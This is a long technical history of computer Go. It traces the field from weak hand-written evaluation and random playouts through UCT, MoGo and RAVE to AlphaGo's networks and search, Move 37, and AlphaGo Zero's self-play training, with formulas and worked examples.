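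Games between programs hid these weaknesses. Müller also analysed the deciding game of the 1999 Ing Cup, in which Go4++ and Goemate mostly surrounded territory and hardly fought. He called it computer Go "at its best" and added that this style hid much of the game's complexity.

### The small board as a natural experiment

Programs were also weak on the 9 by 9 board, which suggests that size was not the only difficulty. A game there lasts about 60 moves, and the number of legal moves starts at 81 and falls by roughly one each turn, so a player has around 50 on average, not many more than in chess. Bouzy and Cazenave estimated the size of the whole game tree at about 10⁸⁵, smaller than that of chess. Yet in 2001, four years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the best Go programs were still far weaker than people on the 9 by 9 board.

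Go-moku, or five in a row, supports the same conclusion. Its 15 by 15 board has 225 points, so a player has far more moves to choose from than in chess, and its game tree, at about 10⁸⁰, is close in size to that of 9 by 9 Go. Victor Allis and his colleagues still solved it in the 1990s. A position with four in a row is easy to judge and leaves the opponent very few sensible replies. A large choice of moves therefore did not make a game hard for computers if a program could identify the moves that mattered.

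One objection is that nobody tried as hard on the small board. Bouzy and Cazenave rejected this explanation, but they also admitted that there were too few 9 by 9 competitions to say which program was best. The computer-go.info archive records a 9 by 9 world championship in Taipei in 1985, and the Computer Olympiad held a 9 by 9 event from 1989. Still, the million-dollar prize was for the full board, and far less effort went into the small board than into chess.

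Later results are a better test of whether scoring was the main obstacle. If it was, better scoring should have improved play even on the small board. Play there did improve after 2006, when the leading programs adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the winner by playing positions out to the end. Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues list two wins over professionals in 2009 by one of these programs, MoGo, which played black in both games and received no handicap beyond the first move. But the new programs also searched differently and ran on faster computers, so their success does not show how much better scoring helped.

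Board size also mattered. No program beat a professional on the full board without a handicap until 2015, about six years after one did so on the small board. Poor evaluation is enough to explain why programs were weak on both boards before 2006, and the full board's size then delayed them further.

### Early neural networks

Nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go, but a computer might be able to learn one. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had already done this in backgammon, reaching the level of the best human players by training a neural network on games against itself. It used temporal difference learning, which adjusts the network's estimate for each position towards its estimate for the next one, and the final estimate towards the actual result.

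In 1994 Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski tried this on 9 by 9 Go. According to Bouzy and Cazenave, their first network had 82 inputs, 40 units in the middle and a single output for the final score, which makes about 3,300 adjustable numbers. It needed 659,000 training games to beat Wally, the weakest program in the public domain.

The researchers then had the network predict who would own each point at the end of the game, instead of one total, which gave it far more feedback per game. They also built in the fact that rotating the board or swapping the colours doesn't change what a position means. The new network beat Wally after 3,000 games against itself, about 220 times fewer than the earlier network had needed. Another version trained against Many Faces of Go on one of its weakest settings (3 out of 20) and learned to beat it in 1,000 games.

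Markus Enzenberger's NeuroGo (1996) gave its network more than the raw board. Ordinary code first worked out the strings, their liberties, whether the opponent could capture them and how close they were to connecting. After 4,500 games against itself, NeuroGo beat Many Faces set to level 8 of 20. It ranked in the top third of an internet ladder for programs, but well below the best.

Bouzy and Cazenave thought that backgammon suited this method because, unlike chess, it depends more on judging the position than on seeing many moves ahead. Go also takes a lot of positional judgement, as they pointed out, but ladders and races to capture have to be calculated move by move. A network that judges positions without searching will miss a capture that takes ten moves. NeuroGo's improvement came largely from hand-written code that did part of this calculation in advance, so it still needed expert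 knowledge. Even so, the experiments did not show that learning was the wrong approach, because the networks were tiny, nobody had combined them with a strong search, and a few thousand games were a lot for the computers of the time.

### Effort, money and machines

Comparing the record with chess is unfair to the Go programmers in some ways. IBM built a massively parallel machine to beat the world chess champion. Until 1998, nearly every Go program was the work of one person, according to computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup*. Chen Zhixing was a retired chemistry professor, and another entrant had studied tax law and worked for an airline. First prize in the contest between programs was about 5,000 dollars, and the million-dollar prize provided no income to programmers while they worked toward it.

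We can't tell from a tournament result how much further a large team would have got with the same methods. We can't even tell why the winner won, especially as many commercial developers kept their methods secret. The three upsets in 2000 also show how much the rankings depended on single blunders.

There is better evidence that the programs were not short of computing power. Nine programmers told the organisers of the 1998 cup whether their programs calculated during the opponent's turn, which would have given them extra computing time. Eight said no, and the ninth said his did so only a little. Chen thought the feature would be easy to add but probably unimportant. Processor speeds were doubling about every two years, but according to the British Go Association's history, the best programs' methods gained little from this. A faster computer could apply a mistaken rule about a dead group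 more quickly, but could not correct it. Faster hardware would help much only with a method whose evaluations improved the longer it ran.

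## Random playouts and tree search: the experiments of 1993 to 2015

In a random playout, the program continues the game from the current position to the end, choosing fast and largely random moves for both players, and counts the score. One playout reveals almost nothing about who is winning, but the average over thousands is a usable estimate, which becomes more precise as the program adds playouts.

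### Replacing the evaluation function

Random playouts suit Go because nearly every move fills a point, so even two random players soon run out of moves, and a full board is easy to count. Two random chess players could move their pieces around for hundreds of moves without a checkmate. Go playouts need only one extra rule: players must not fill in their own eyes. Without it, random players would keep killing their own living groups, and the game would never finish.

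This is enough to give the right answer for the black group with the empty points a, b and c, where counting captured stones gave the wrong one. If Black has played b, the group has two eyes and survives every playout. If White has played b, a random white move eventually captures the group, unless White's surrounding stones are captured first.

*Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) introduced Gobble, the first Go program to choose moves using random playouts. After 10,000 playouts from the empty 9 by 9 board, Gobble valued the points around the centre at about 5 points each and the corners at only 1 or 2. It therefore favoured a first move near the middle, which is correct on a small board, without having been programmed to. Brügmann estimated its strength at about 25 kyu, somewhat better than a person who has played a few games. It defended territory along the edge poorly and made many pointless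 threats, because the random opponent in its playouts often failed to answer them.

Ten years later, Bouzy and Helmstetter had computers that could play 7,000 to 10,000 random 9 by 9 games a second. Their two playout programs, Olga and Oleg, contained almost no Go knowledge but were about as strong on the small board as Indigo, a program to which Bouzy had spent years adding such knowledge. GNU Go still beat both by more than 30 points a game on average. On the full board, it won seven games against Oleg by an average of 83 points. Bouzy and Helmstetter also tested simulated annealing, a technique from physics that gradually reduces the randomness of the moves. Brügmann had considered this the main idea of his program. Annealing gained 1.6 points a game, within the margin of error of about 3 points.

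### From averages to a tree

Precise estimates need many playouts, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of playouts. Estimating a winning rate to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 playouts, according to Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*. Doing this for all 81 opening moves on the 9×9 board would have taken the program Oleg more than a minute, most of it spent on obviously bad moves.

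More playouts also can't correct the error that comes from averaging over random replies. Suppose Black makes a threat, and 19 of White's 20 possible replies lose. Random playouts would put Black's chances near 95%, although a competent opponent will find the one reply that wins. The program has to look for that reply, which means combining playouts with a search tree.

The obvious way to combine tree search with random playouts is to run minimax on playout averages at the ends of the branches. Bouzy and Helmstetter tried this with a two-move search, and their programs became slightly weaker. They suspected that minimax was picking out the luckiest estimates. If eleven moves all have a true value of 0 and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate will average about 1.6. Minimax adds such errors at each level because it takes the maximum for one player and the minimum for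 the other.

Rémi Coulom found a way around this in 2006 with the program Crazy Stone. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* showed that a plain average estimates a position's value better than the value of the best move does after a few playouts, but worse after many. After 128 playouts, the best move's value overestimated a position by 37 points on average, whereas the plain average was about 3 points too low. After 262,144 playouts, the best move's value was slightly more accurate. Crazy Stone therefore shifted gradually from the average to the best move's value as a position accumulated playouts.

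Crazy Stone won 61 of 100 games against Indigo on the small board. Against GNU Go it won 25% of its games with 4 minutes per game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Each figure comes from 100 games and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so these matches alone do not establish how much the extra time helped. Later experiments with MoGo established this.

### The four steps and the UCT rule

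Coulom's method became known as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The program keeps a tree of positions in memory, with the number of visits and the average result for each move, and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, it follows the tree downwards, choosing a move at each position by a fixed rule.
2. Expansion: when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds that position.
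3. Playout: from there it plays the game out to the end with fast, partly random moves.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the statistics of every move it followed in the tree.

In the example of Black's threat, one white reply soon has better results than the others, so the search chooses it more often. When 900 of 1,000 visits have gone to that reply, Black's average for the threat has fallen to 10%. A plain average therefore approaches the minimax value if the search concentrates on the best moves.

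The rule for the first step has to balance two aims: spending visits on the moves that look best, and checking that the others are not better than they look. A gambler faces the same problem with a row of slot machines whose payouts are unknown. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took a rule from the mathematics of such gambling problems and applied it at every position in the tree. They called the method UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It chooses the move with the largest value of

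mean + c√(ln N / n)

where the mean is the move's average result so far (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, ln is the natural logarithm and c is a constant that the programmer picks. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the move receives visits and grows slowly while the search is trying other moves. At positions where the opponent is to move, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

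Here is the calculation for a position with 100 visits and c = 0.5.

| Move | Visits | Mean | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The search tries C next, although C has the worst average, because ten visits are too few to rule it out. If the playout is a loss, C's total drops to 0.69 and the search tries B next. If it is a win, C's total rises to 0.78 and the search tries C again. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, which at this point is A.

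### What the convergence proof promises

UCT never abandons a move, because a move's bonus keeps growing while other moves are visited. Kocsis and Szepesvári published a proof that the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of visits increases. Other mathematicians later found a gap in the proof and established convergence for a version with a different bonus. Weaker moves take up little of the search. If the means of A and C stayed at 0.55 and 0.40, C would receive only about 150 of the first million visits.

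The theorem guarantees that UCT eventually finds the right move, but this can take a long time. In tests on random game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of visits UCT needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of final positions, as the work of alpha-beta search does in its best case. At that rate, looking just ten moves ahead with 250 legal moves each time would take on the order of 10¹² visits.

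Some trees are far worse. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), Coquelin and Munos constructed one for a single player who can stop or continue at each of 16 steps. The reward for stopping is 15/16 at the first step, 14/16 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. The reward for continuing all 16 times is 1. At every step, stopping gives a higher reward than anything the search has yet found further on, so the search keeps going back to the earlier exits. Orseau and Munos derived inequalities for this tree in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024). These imply that UCT, with the bonus from the original analysis, needs more than 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ visits to find the best path. A computer could check all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths in well under a second. A program that recorded which exits it had already settled would escape this trap, but a game can contain the same trap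 in forms that are harder to recognise. Orseau and Munos proved a similar result for AlphaGo's selection rule when its network gives both moves equal probability.

UCT is therefore efficient when most continuations of a good move also look fairly good, and very inefficient when the best move depends on one precise line among many bad ones. This may be part of the reason UCT worked well in Go while attempts to repeat its success in chess failed, a difference noted by Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*.

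### MoGo and the experiments on its parts

The first Go program to use UCT was MoGo, which Wang and Gelly, in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, described in 2007. Its playouts were not purely random. After each move by the opponent, the player in the playout went through four rules in order:

1. If the move left some of the player's stones with a single liberty, try to save them.
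2. Otherwise, if the eight points around the move match one of a few small patterns, such as a cut, play the pattern's move.
3. Otherwise, capture something if possible.
4. Otherwise, play at random.

These rules were much simpler than the libraries of the hand-written programs. They were meant to produce plausible local sequences, in which players answer each other's threats, but a playout still had to run in a fraction of a millisecond.

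MoGo's second improvement addressed the shortage of data deep in the tree, where most moves have had few visits or none. Gobble had already used a shortcut for this called all-moves-as-first, which credited a playout's result to every move the player made in it, not just the first. One playout then provides information about dozens of moves. When Bouzy and Helmstetter tested the shortcut in Olga, it cut the time for a 9 by 9 game from more than two hours to five minutes. But it also worsened Olga's results by almost 15 points a game, because the value of a move often depends on when a player makes it.

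Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, kept the speed and removed most of the damage. Their method, RAVE (rapid action value estimation), keeps both averages for each move and gives the all-moves-as-first average a weight β, which falls as the visits accumulate. One version uses

β = √(k / (3N + k))

where N is the number of visits to the position, and k is the number at which both averages should count equally.

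In one of their examples, Black has had six playouts from a position. Move a came first in two of them and lost both, while move b came first in three and won two. B has the better record as a first move, but Black won three of the five playouts in which a appeared at any stage and only two of the five with b. With k = 1,000 and six visits, β is 0.99, so the combined values are about 0.59 for a and 0.40 for b, and the search tries a. β falls to one half after 1,000 visits and about 0.06 after 100,000, so if the any-stage win rates are misleading, they eventually have little effect on the choice of move.

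Gelly and Silver measured RAVE's effect on the small board against GNU Go, with 3,000 playouts per move and 2,300 games for each setting. MoGo won 24% of its games without RAVE and between 50% and 60% with it, depending on k. Adding initial values that another program had learned from self-play raised this to 69%. RAVE clearly caused the improvement in this program, since both versions had the same number of playouts and the margin of error was about two percentage points. However, the review *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) warns that RAVE can weaken a program when the information from its playouts is unreliable.

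Unexpectedly, MoGo with RAVE played best with c set to zero, which removes the exploration bonus that defines UCT. Gelly and Silver attributed this to RAVE updating the values of even neglected moves, since those moves turn up later in other playouts. They had tested only up to tens of thousands of playouts per move, and thought the bonus might matter again with millions.

More playouts made MoGo stronger on the small board. The Elo ratings come from a server where programs play each other and GNU Go has a fixed rating of 1800.

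| Playouts per move | Wins against GNU Go | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 69% | 1960 |
| 10,000 | 82% | 2110 |
| 20,000 to 300,000 (10 minutes per game) | 92% | 2320 |
| the same time, with better RAVE weights and tuning | 97% | 2480 |

On the 13 by 13 board, each doubling of the number of playouts added about 100 Elo points, which meant the stronger version won 64% of games against the weaker one. Hand-written programs had gained little from faster computers, but MCTS programs improved with more computing power. Ratings from games among programs can overstate progress against people, though, especially when many of the opponents are versions of the same program and share the same weaknesses.

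### Why a better player can give worse playouts

Using a stronger player in the playouts can make the search weaker, although it seems natural that it would make the estimates more accurate. In 2007, Gelly and Silver tested this in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* by replacing MoGo's hand-written playout rules with a policy learned by self-play. The learned policy beat the rules when each played on its own. In the search, it did better than random moves but worse than MoGo's rules.

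Playouts are used to predict the winner, which works only if the two sides' mistakes roughly cancel out. A policy that attacks very well and defends badly could win most of its games against a random player, but in playouts it would kill groups that are actually safe, and every average would be wrong in the same direction. A weaker policy that attacks and defends equally badly could give better averages.

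David Silver and Gerald Tesauro turned this idea into a training method called simulation balancing. It adjusts the playout policy so that its average results match the values from a much deeper search, and ignores how good individual moves are. In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, Huang, Coulom and Lin used it on the 9 by 9 board to improve the playouts of Erica, a program that later won the 2010 Computer Olympiad on the full board.

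### From nine handicap stones to four

Programs improved quickly on the full board. The best hand-written ones had reached 5 kyu on the Kiseido Go Server, where people and programs play online. By 2011 Zen, an MCTS program with more elaborate Go knowledge in its playouts, was ranked 4 dan there, eight ranks higher and within the top 5% of the server's 30,000 ranked players. Many Faces of Go, which had lost in 1998 despite a 29-stone head start, reached 2 dan after its author combined his old code with MCTS.

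Programs also began to win handicap games against professionals. According to GNU Go's *Monte Carlo Go*, a chapter of its manual, MoGo was the first program to beat a professional with nine stones. These are some of the best-known wins:

| Year | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 |
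| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 |

MoGo ran on 800 processors of the Dutch national supercomputer for the 2009 game. The table lists only wins, each from a single game, so a difference of one stone between two rows means little. But the drop from nine stones to four in four years is too large to explain by luck, especially as the server ranks, which are based on many more games, rose over the same period.

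Progress against professionals then slowed. In 2014 Crazy Stone beat another 9-dan professional, Yoda Norimoto, again after receiving four handicap stones. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) called programs "by far weaker than the best human players", although the gap had narrowed a great deal.

### Positions that random play misjudges

Coulom attributed most of Crazy Stone's early losses against GNU Go to deep tactics such as ladders and long capturing races, which GNU Go's specialised searches handled easily. Crazy Stone won its games by judging the whole board better.

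Random playouts can misjudge a capturing race. Suppose Black needs five more moves to capture a white group, and White needs six to capture the black group next to it. If both players fill liberties in turn, Black wins the race even if White starts. In a random playout, the players fill these liberties at random times, between moves elsewhere. If the next useful move is equally likely to come from either side, Black finishes first in only 62% of playouts. Running a million playouts would estimate that figure precisely but would not correct the error. If Black has to win three separate races of this kind to win the game, the playouts put Black's chances at about 24%, even though the win is certain.

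The tree search can correct the estimate only by following the race to its end. That takes nine or ten exact moves in a row, each among a couple of hundred alternatives that score almost as well in the playouts. White can also make threats elsewhere on the board that Black must answer, which pushes the end of the race deeper into the tree. The situation resembles Coquelin and Munos's bad example, where the search has to keep following a long, narrow path while other choices look better. RAVE doesn't help much, because the value of a move in a race depends on its exact timing.

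Programmers fixed individual cases. MoGo's team, for example, added a rule that made playouts use the key point of simple dead shapes, such as b in the three-point group. With this and several other refinements, the new version won 55% of its games against the 2007 version on the small board and 53% on the full board, at 100,000 playouts per move. This was a small gain for a good deal of expert work. Programmers had begun to face the old problem of writing down Go knowledge by hand, though their programs were now much stronger.

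### Networks that predict expert moves

Programs could also learn that knowledge from game records. Coulom had done this in 2007 with small patterns. In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, he treated each move in 652 expert games as a win for its pattern over the patterns of all other legal moves, and gave every pattern a rating. The highest-rated move was the expert's choice in 34.9% of positions. Crazy Stone used these ratings to decide which moves to search first, and on the full board it caught up with the best hand-written programs.

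In 2014 and 2015, three groups replaced the patterns with deep convolutional networks, the type of neural network that had recently greatly improved image recognition. They trained the networks on expert games to predict the next move. Such a network applies the same small detectors at every point of the board, and its later layers can respond to larger shapes.

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh trained a network that predicted 41% and 44% of the moves in two collections of games. It usually beat GNU Go without looking ahead, by playing the move to which it gave the highest probability. A few days later, Chris Maddison and colleagues, including Silver and Erica's author Huang, published *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their 12-layer network predicted 55% of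 expert moves. Without any search, it won 97% of its games against GNU Go and played about as well as a strong MCTS program that simulated a million or more positions for every move.

A high prediction rate doesn't guarantee strong play, since a network can match the expert in most positions and still lose the game by misreading one capture. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu of Facebook measured how much search added to a network's strength. Their network ranked 3 dan on the Kiseido server by itself and 5 dan when it guided an MCTS program, level with Zen and Crazy Stone. The network proposed moves, but the program still used playouts to estimate who was winning.

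## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move and learn

Unlike Tian and Zhu's program, AlphaGo had a neural network for estimating who was winning as well as one for proposing moves. Silver and colleagues' paper introducing AlphaGo describes how DeepMind trained the networks in three stages.

### Training AlphaGo

In the first stage, a policy network learned to predict human moves. DeepMind trained it on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the Kiseido Go Server by people ranked 6 to 9 dan. For each position, training adjusted the network to give a higher probability to the move the player had chosen. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). In positions held back for testing, the move the network rated most probable matched the human's choice 57% of the time.

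The network's input was a stack of 48 grids, each the size of the board. Some grids showed the positions of the stones, but ordinary code calculated the contents of most of them, such as how many liberties each string had and how many stones a move would capture. Two grids marked moves that would win a ladder or escape from one, so the network did not have to do a long calculation that it would have had trouble learning. NeuroGo had also used inputs calculated by ordinary code twenty years earlier.

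One prediction took 3 milliseconds, far too slow for playouts, so DeepMind also trained a crude policy on small patterns of stones. It matched the human move only 24% of the time but took just 2 microseconds.

The second stage was reinforcement learning by self-play. A copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Varying the opponent kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. After a day of training, it won more than 80% of its games against the network that had learned only from people. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, an MCTS program ranked 2 dan that ran 100,000 playouts per move.

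In the third stage, DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner from a position. When trained on the human games, the network memorised them and who had won, because each game supplied about 180 positions with the same result and neighbouring positions differed by a single stone. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

To keep the value network from memorising games, DeepMind generated 30 million new ones and used only one position from each. For every game, the computer picked a random move number up to 450. A network trained on human games played the moves before that number, the computer then made one completely random legal move, and a network trained by self-play finished the game for both sides. The training example was the position just after the random move, together with the game's final result. The value network's error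 was then almost the same on positions used in training (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

The value network estimates who would win if the self-play network played both sides, not who would win with perfect play. Dean points out that we have no direct way to get data on games against the strongest possible opponent. Still, one evaluation was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the self-play network, and it used about a 15,000th of the computation.

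### The selection rule

AlphaGo's search is a form of MCTS, but it chooses which move to explore differently from UCT. In UCT, every unvisited move has the same claim to a visit, so the search has to try all 250 or so before it can concentrate on any of them. AlphaGo takes the policy network's probability for each move, called the prior, and chooses the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

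where Q is the move's average result so far, P is its prior, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The bonus is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as they receive visits.

Here are two of the moves in a position with 100 visits and c = 1.5. Results range from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average Q | Bonus | Total |
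|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.02 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The search tries B next, although the policy network considers A 25 times as likely. B's two visits went slightly better than A's sixty, and two visits are too few to settle the matter. If both averages stay where they are and these two moves share all the remaining visits, B overtakes A when the position has had about 900 visits. The prior therefore decides where the search looks first, and has less and less influence after that. (AlphaGo measured results from −1 to +1 and set c to 5, which corresponds to 2.5 on the scale used here.)

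When the search reaches a position at the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. If the value network gives a 70% chance of winning and the playout is a loss, the position scores 0.35 on that visit. The backup step is the same as in other MCTS programs. If the move with the most visits does not also have the best average when the search ends, AlphaGo searches longer before it plays.

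AlphaGo took its priors from the network trained on human games, even though the self-play version was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that the human-trained network worked better in the search, presumably because people choose from a varied set of promising moves while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. MoGo's developers had similarly found that using a stronger player for playouts weakened the search.

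### Move 37

The best-known example of the search choosing a move that the prior did not favour came in March 2016, in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. At move 37, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre. It was on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players normally consider for this move. Almost all the commentators agreed that no human would have played it, and Lee Sedol took more than 12 minutes to reply.

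DeepMind's engineers looked up the probability of a human choosing the move and found that it was about 1 in 10,000. According to Dean, this figure came from the human-trained policy network, so it was the move's prior and counted against it. With the settings in the example above, an unvisited move with this prior has a bonus of 0.0015 after 100 visits to the position. After a million visits the bonus would be 0.15, but ten visits to the move would cut it to 0.014. Such a move can end up with the most visits only if its average result is clearly better than those of the moves people prefer.

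The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* reaches the same conclusion and adds that the playouts were random, so the same program might not have played the move every time. The other half of each evaluation came from the value network, which was trained on games between programs and could give a high value to a position that people seldom aimed for.

AlphaGo's search began with the moves that strong amateurs would choose, but it still found move 37. A Go professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture described AlphaGo's decisions as free of the tradition and teaching of human play. That description fits the later versions better than it fits AlphaGo.

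In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis with the program KataGo, KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played in the same place as AlphaGo. This agreement doesn't prove that the move was good, but it makes a lucky accident unlikely. Kierulf's *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016), written on the day of the game, pointed out that the stone worked together with two earlier moves, 15 and 29, and that AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory in that area.

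The rest of the game better shows why AlphaGo was strong. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo's estimate had put it ahead from about the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was winning. The American Go E-Journal took this as evidence that AlphaGo could evaluate positions well, which had been the main obstacle for earlier programs.

### The matches of 2015 to 2017

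AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, in October 2015. In the five formal games, each player had an hour plus overtime. In the five informal games, they had only the overtime, 30 seconds a move. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2. Both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. The version that played used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

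Five months later, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing the fourth game after what Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* calls a brilliant 78th move by Lee. By then DeepMind had enlarged the networks and moved them to 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. It had also changed the value network's training games, which now came from the full program, including search, playing quickly against itself. DeepMind repeated this several times, using each improved value network to produce better games for training the next one.

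In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Later that year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0, according to a University of Alberta timeline. These results leave little doubt that AlphaGo was stronger than any human by 2017.

### One network and no human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which replaced AlphaGo's three training stages with a single loop that starts from random play.

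AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and +1 for the expected result. Its only inputs are whose turn it is and where the stones are in the current position and the seven before it. The earlier positions are included because of the ko rule, which depends on them. The search uses the same selection rule as before, with p as the prior. At the edge of the tree, it uses v alone, with no random playouts, though the method is still called Monte Carlo tree search.

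The training loop has three steps:

1. The program plays against itself, with 1,600 visits of search for every move.
2. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z. The new network then guides the search in the next games.

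The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, adds up three terms:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + k Σ θ²

The squared difference (z − v)² is the error in the value. The middle term, the cross-entropy, is the sum of −π ln p over all moves, and it is lowest when p equals π. The last term is the sum of the squares of the network's adjustable numbers θ, multiplied by a constant k, here 0.0001. This penalty discourages large numbers, which helps prevent the memorising that had spoiled the first value network.

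The surrounded black group with the empty points a, b and c illustrates one training step. It is White's turn, and White can kill the group only by playing b. Suppose the network prefers a and the search divides its 1,600 visits among the three moves.

| White's move | Network's p | Visits | Search's π |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 400 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.20 | 80 | 0.05 |

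The cross-entropy is 0.25 × 0.69 + 0.70 × 1.20 + 0.05 × 1.61, or about 1.10. It would be 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched those from the search. If the network gave a value of 0.2 and White won the game, the value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training therefore raises the probability of b, lowers the other two, and moves the value up towards 1. Each step changes the network very little, because it uses the same numbers θ for every other position.

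### Why search can teach the network

The search improves on the network's move choices because it evaluates the positions that follow. In this example, the network gives a the higher probability. But when the search tries the reply at b, it reaches a position where Black has two eyes, which gets a low value. This lowers a's average, so the visits shift to b. Once the network has been trained to favor b immediately, the next search can use its visits to explore later moves, and the new results become training data.

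This gives much more precise feedback than the self-play stage of the original AlphaGo. Suppose White had played move a by mistake, let the group live and won anyway because Black made an error elsewhere. The self-play stage would have made move a more likely because White won, and it would have needed many other games to cancel this out. In AlphaGo Zero, the result affects only the value. The policy learns from the search, which still favours move b whoever wins the game.

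At the start of training, the network's values are meaningless and give the search little guidance. But near the end of a game, the search reaches finished positions, which the rules score exactly. The value output can learn to recognise won and lost positions close to the end, and a search from a few moves earlier can then use those values. As this repeats, the values gradually become accurate for positions nearer the opening.

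The search can still be wrong, however. If the network gives a good move a prior near zero, the search may never try that move and so can't correct the network. During self-play, DeepMind therefore mixed random noise into the priors of the current position, with a weight of 25%. The search can also pass on an error if the value output misjudges all the positions the search reaches. As a safeguard, each new version of the network had to win at least 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before it could produce training games. An equally strong version would win that many by luck only about once in forty attempts.

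### Three days and forty days

In a first run of three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. After three hours it tried to capture as many stones as possible, as human beginners do. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of life and death, and by 70 hours they included several fights at once and complicated kos. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer new variations. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though people learn them in their first lessons. The original AlphaGo did not have to learn them, because its programmers had included the outcomes of ladders in its input.

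After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, running on 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. A second training run, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and 29 million games, and the resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method and type of network, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs and the playouts.

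The finished program needed four TPUs to play a game, but training required far more. At around 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million games of the short run contain about a billion searches of 0.4 seconds each. Played one after another, the games would have taken more than 12 years, so DeepMind must have run over a thousand at once.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same idea, which they called expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A tree search (the slow expert) finds good moves, and a network (the fast apprentice) is trained to imitate them and then guides the search. Their first version, which had only a policy network, appeared after DeepMind submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper but before DeepMind published it.

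Small experiments in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, show the method's steps separately. On a 9 by 9 board, a network first learned from an ordinary MCTS program that had no network. After training on 400,000 positions, the network without any search played about as well as that program, winning 87 of 162 games. When the network then guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original program. Doubling the number of visits without a network gave a winning rate of only 56%.

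Anthony and colleagues also compared two ways of imitating the expert. One network learned only which move the search had chosen, and the other learned the share of the search's visits that each move received, as in AlphaGo Zero. Both predicted the search's choice about equally often, but the one trained on visits was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, their visits are nearly even, so the network is penalized little for confusing them. Training can then focus on positions where a wrong choice matters.

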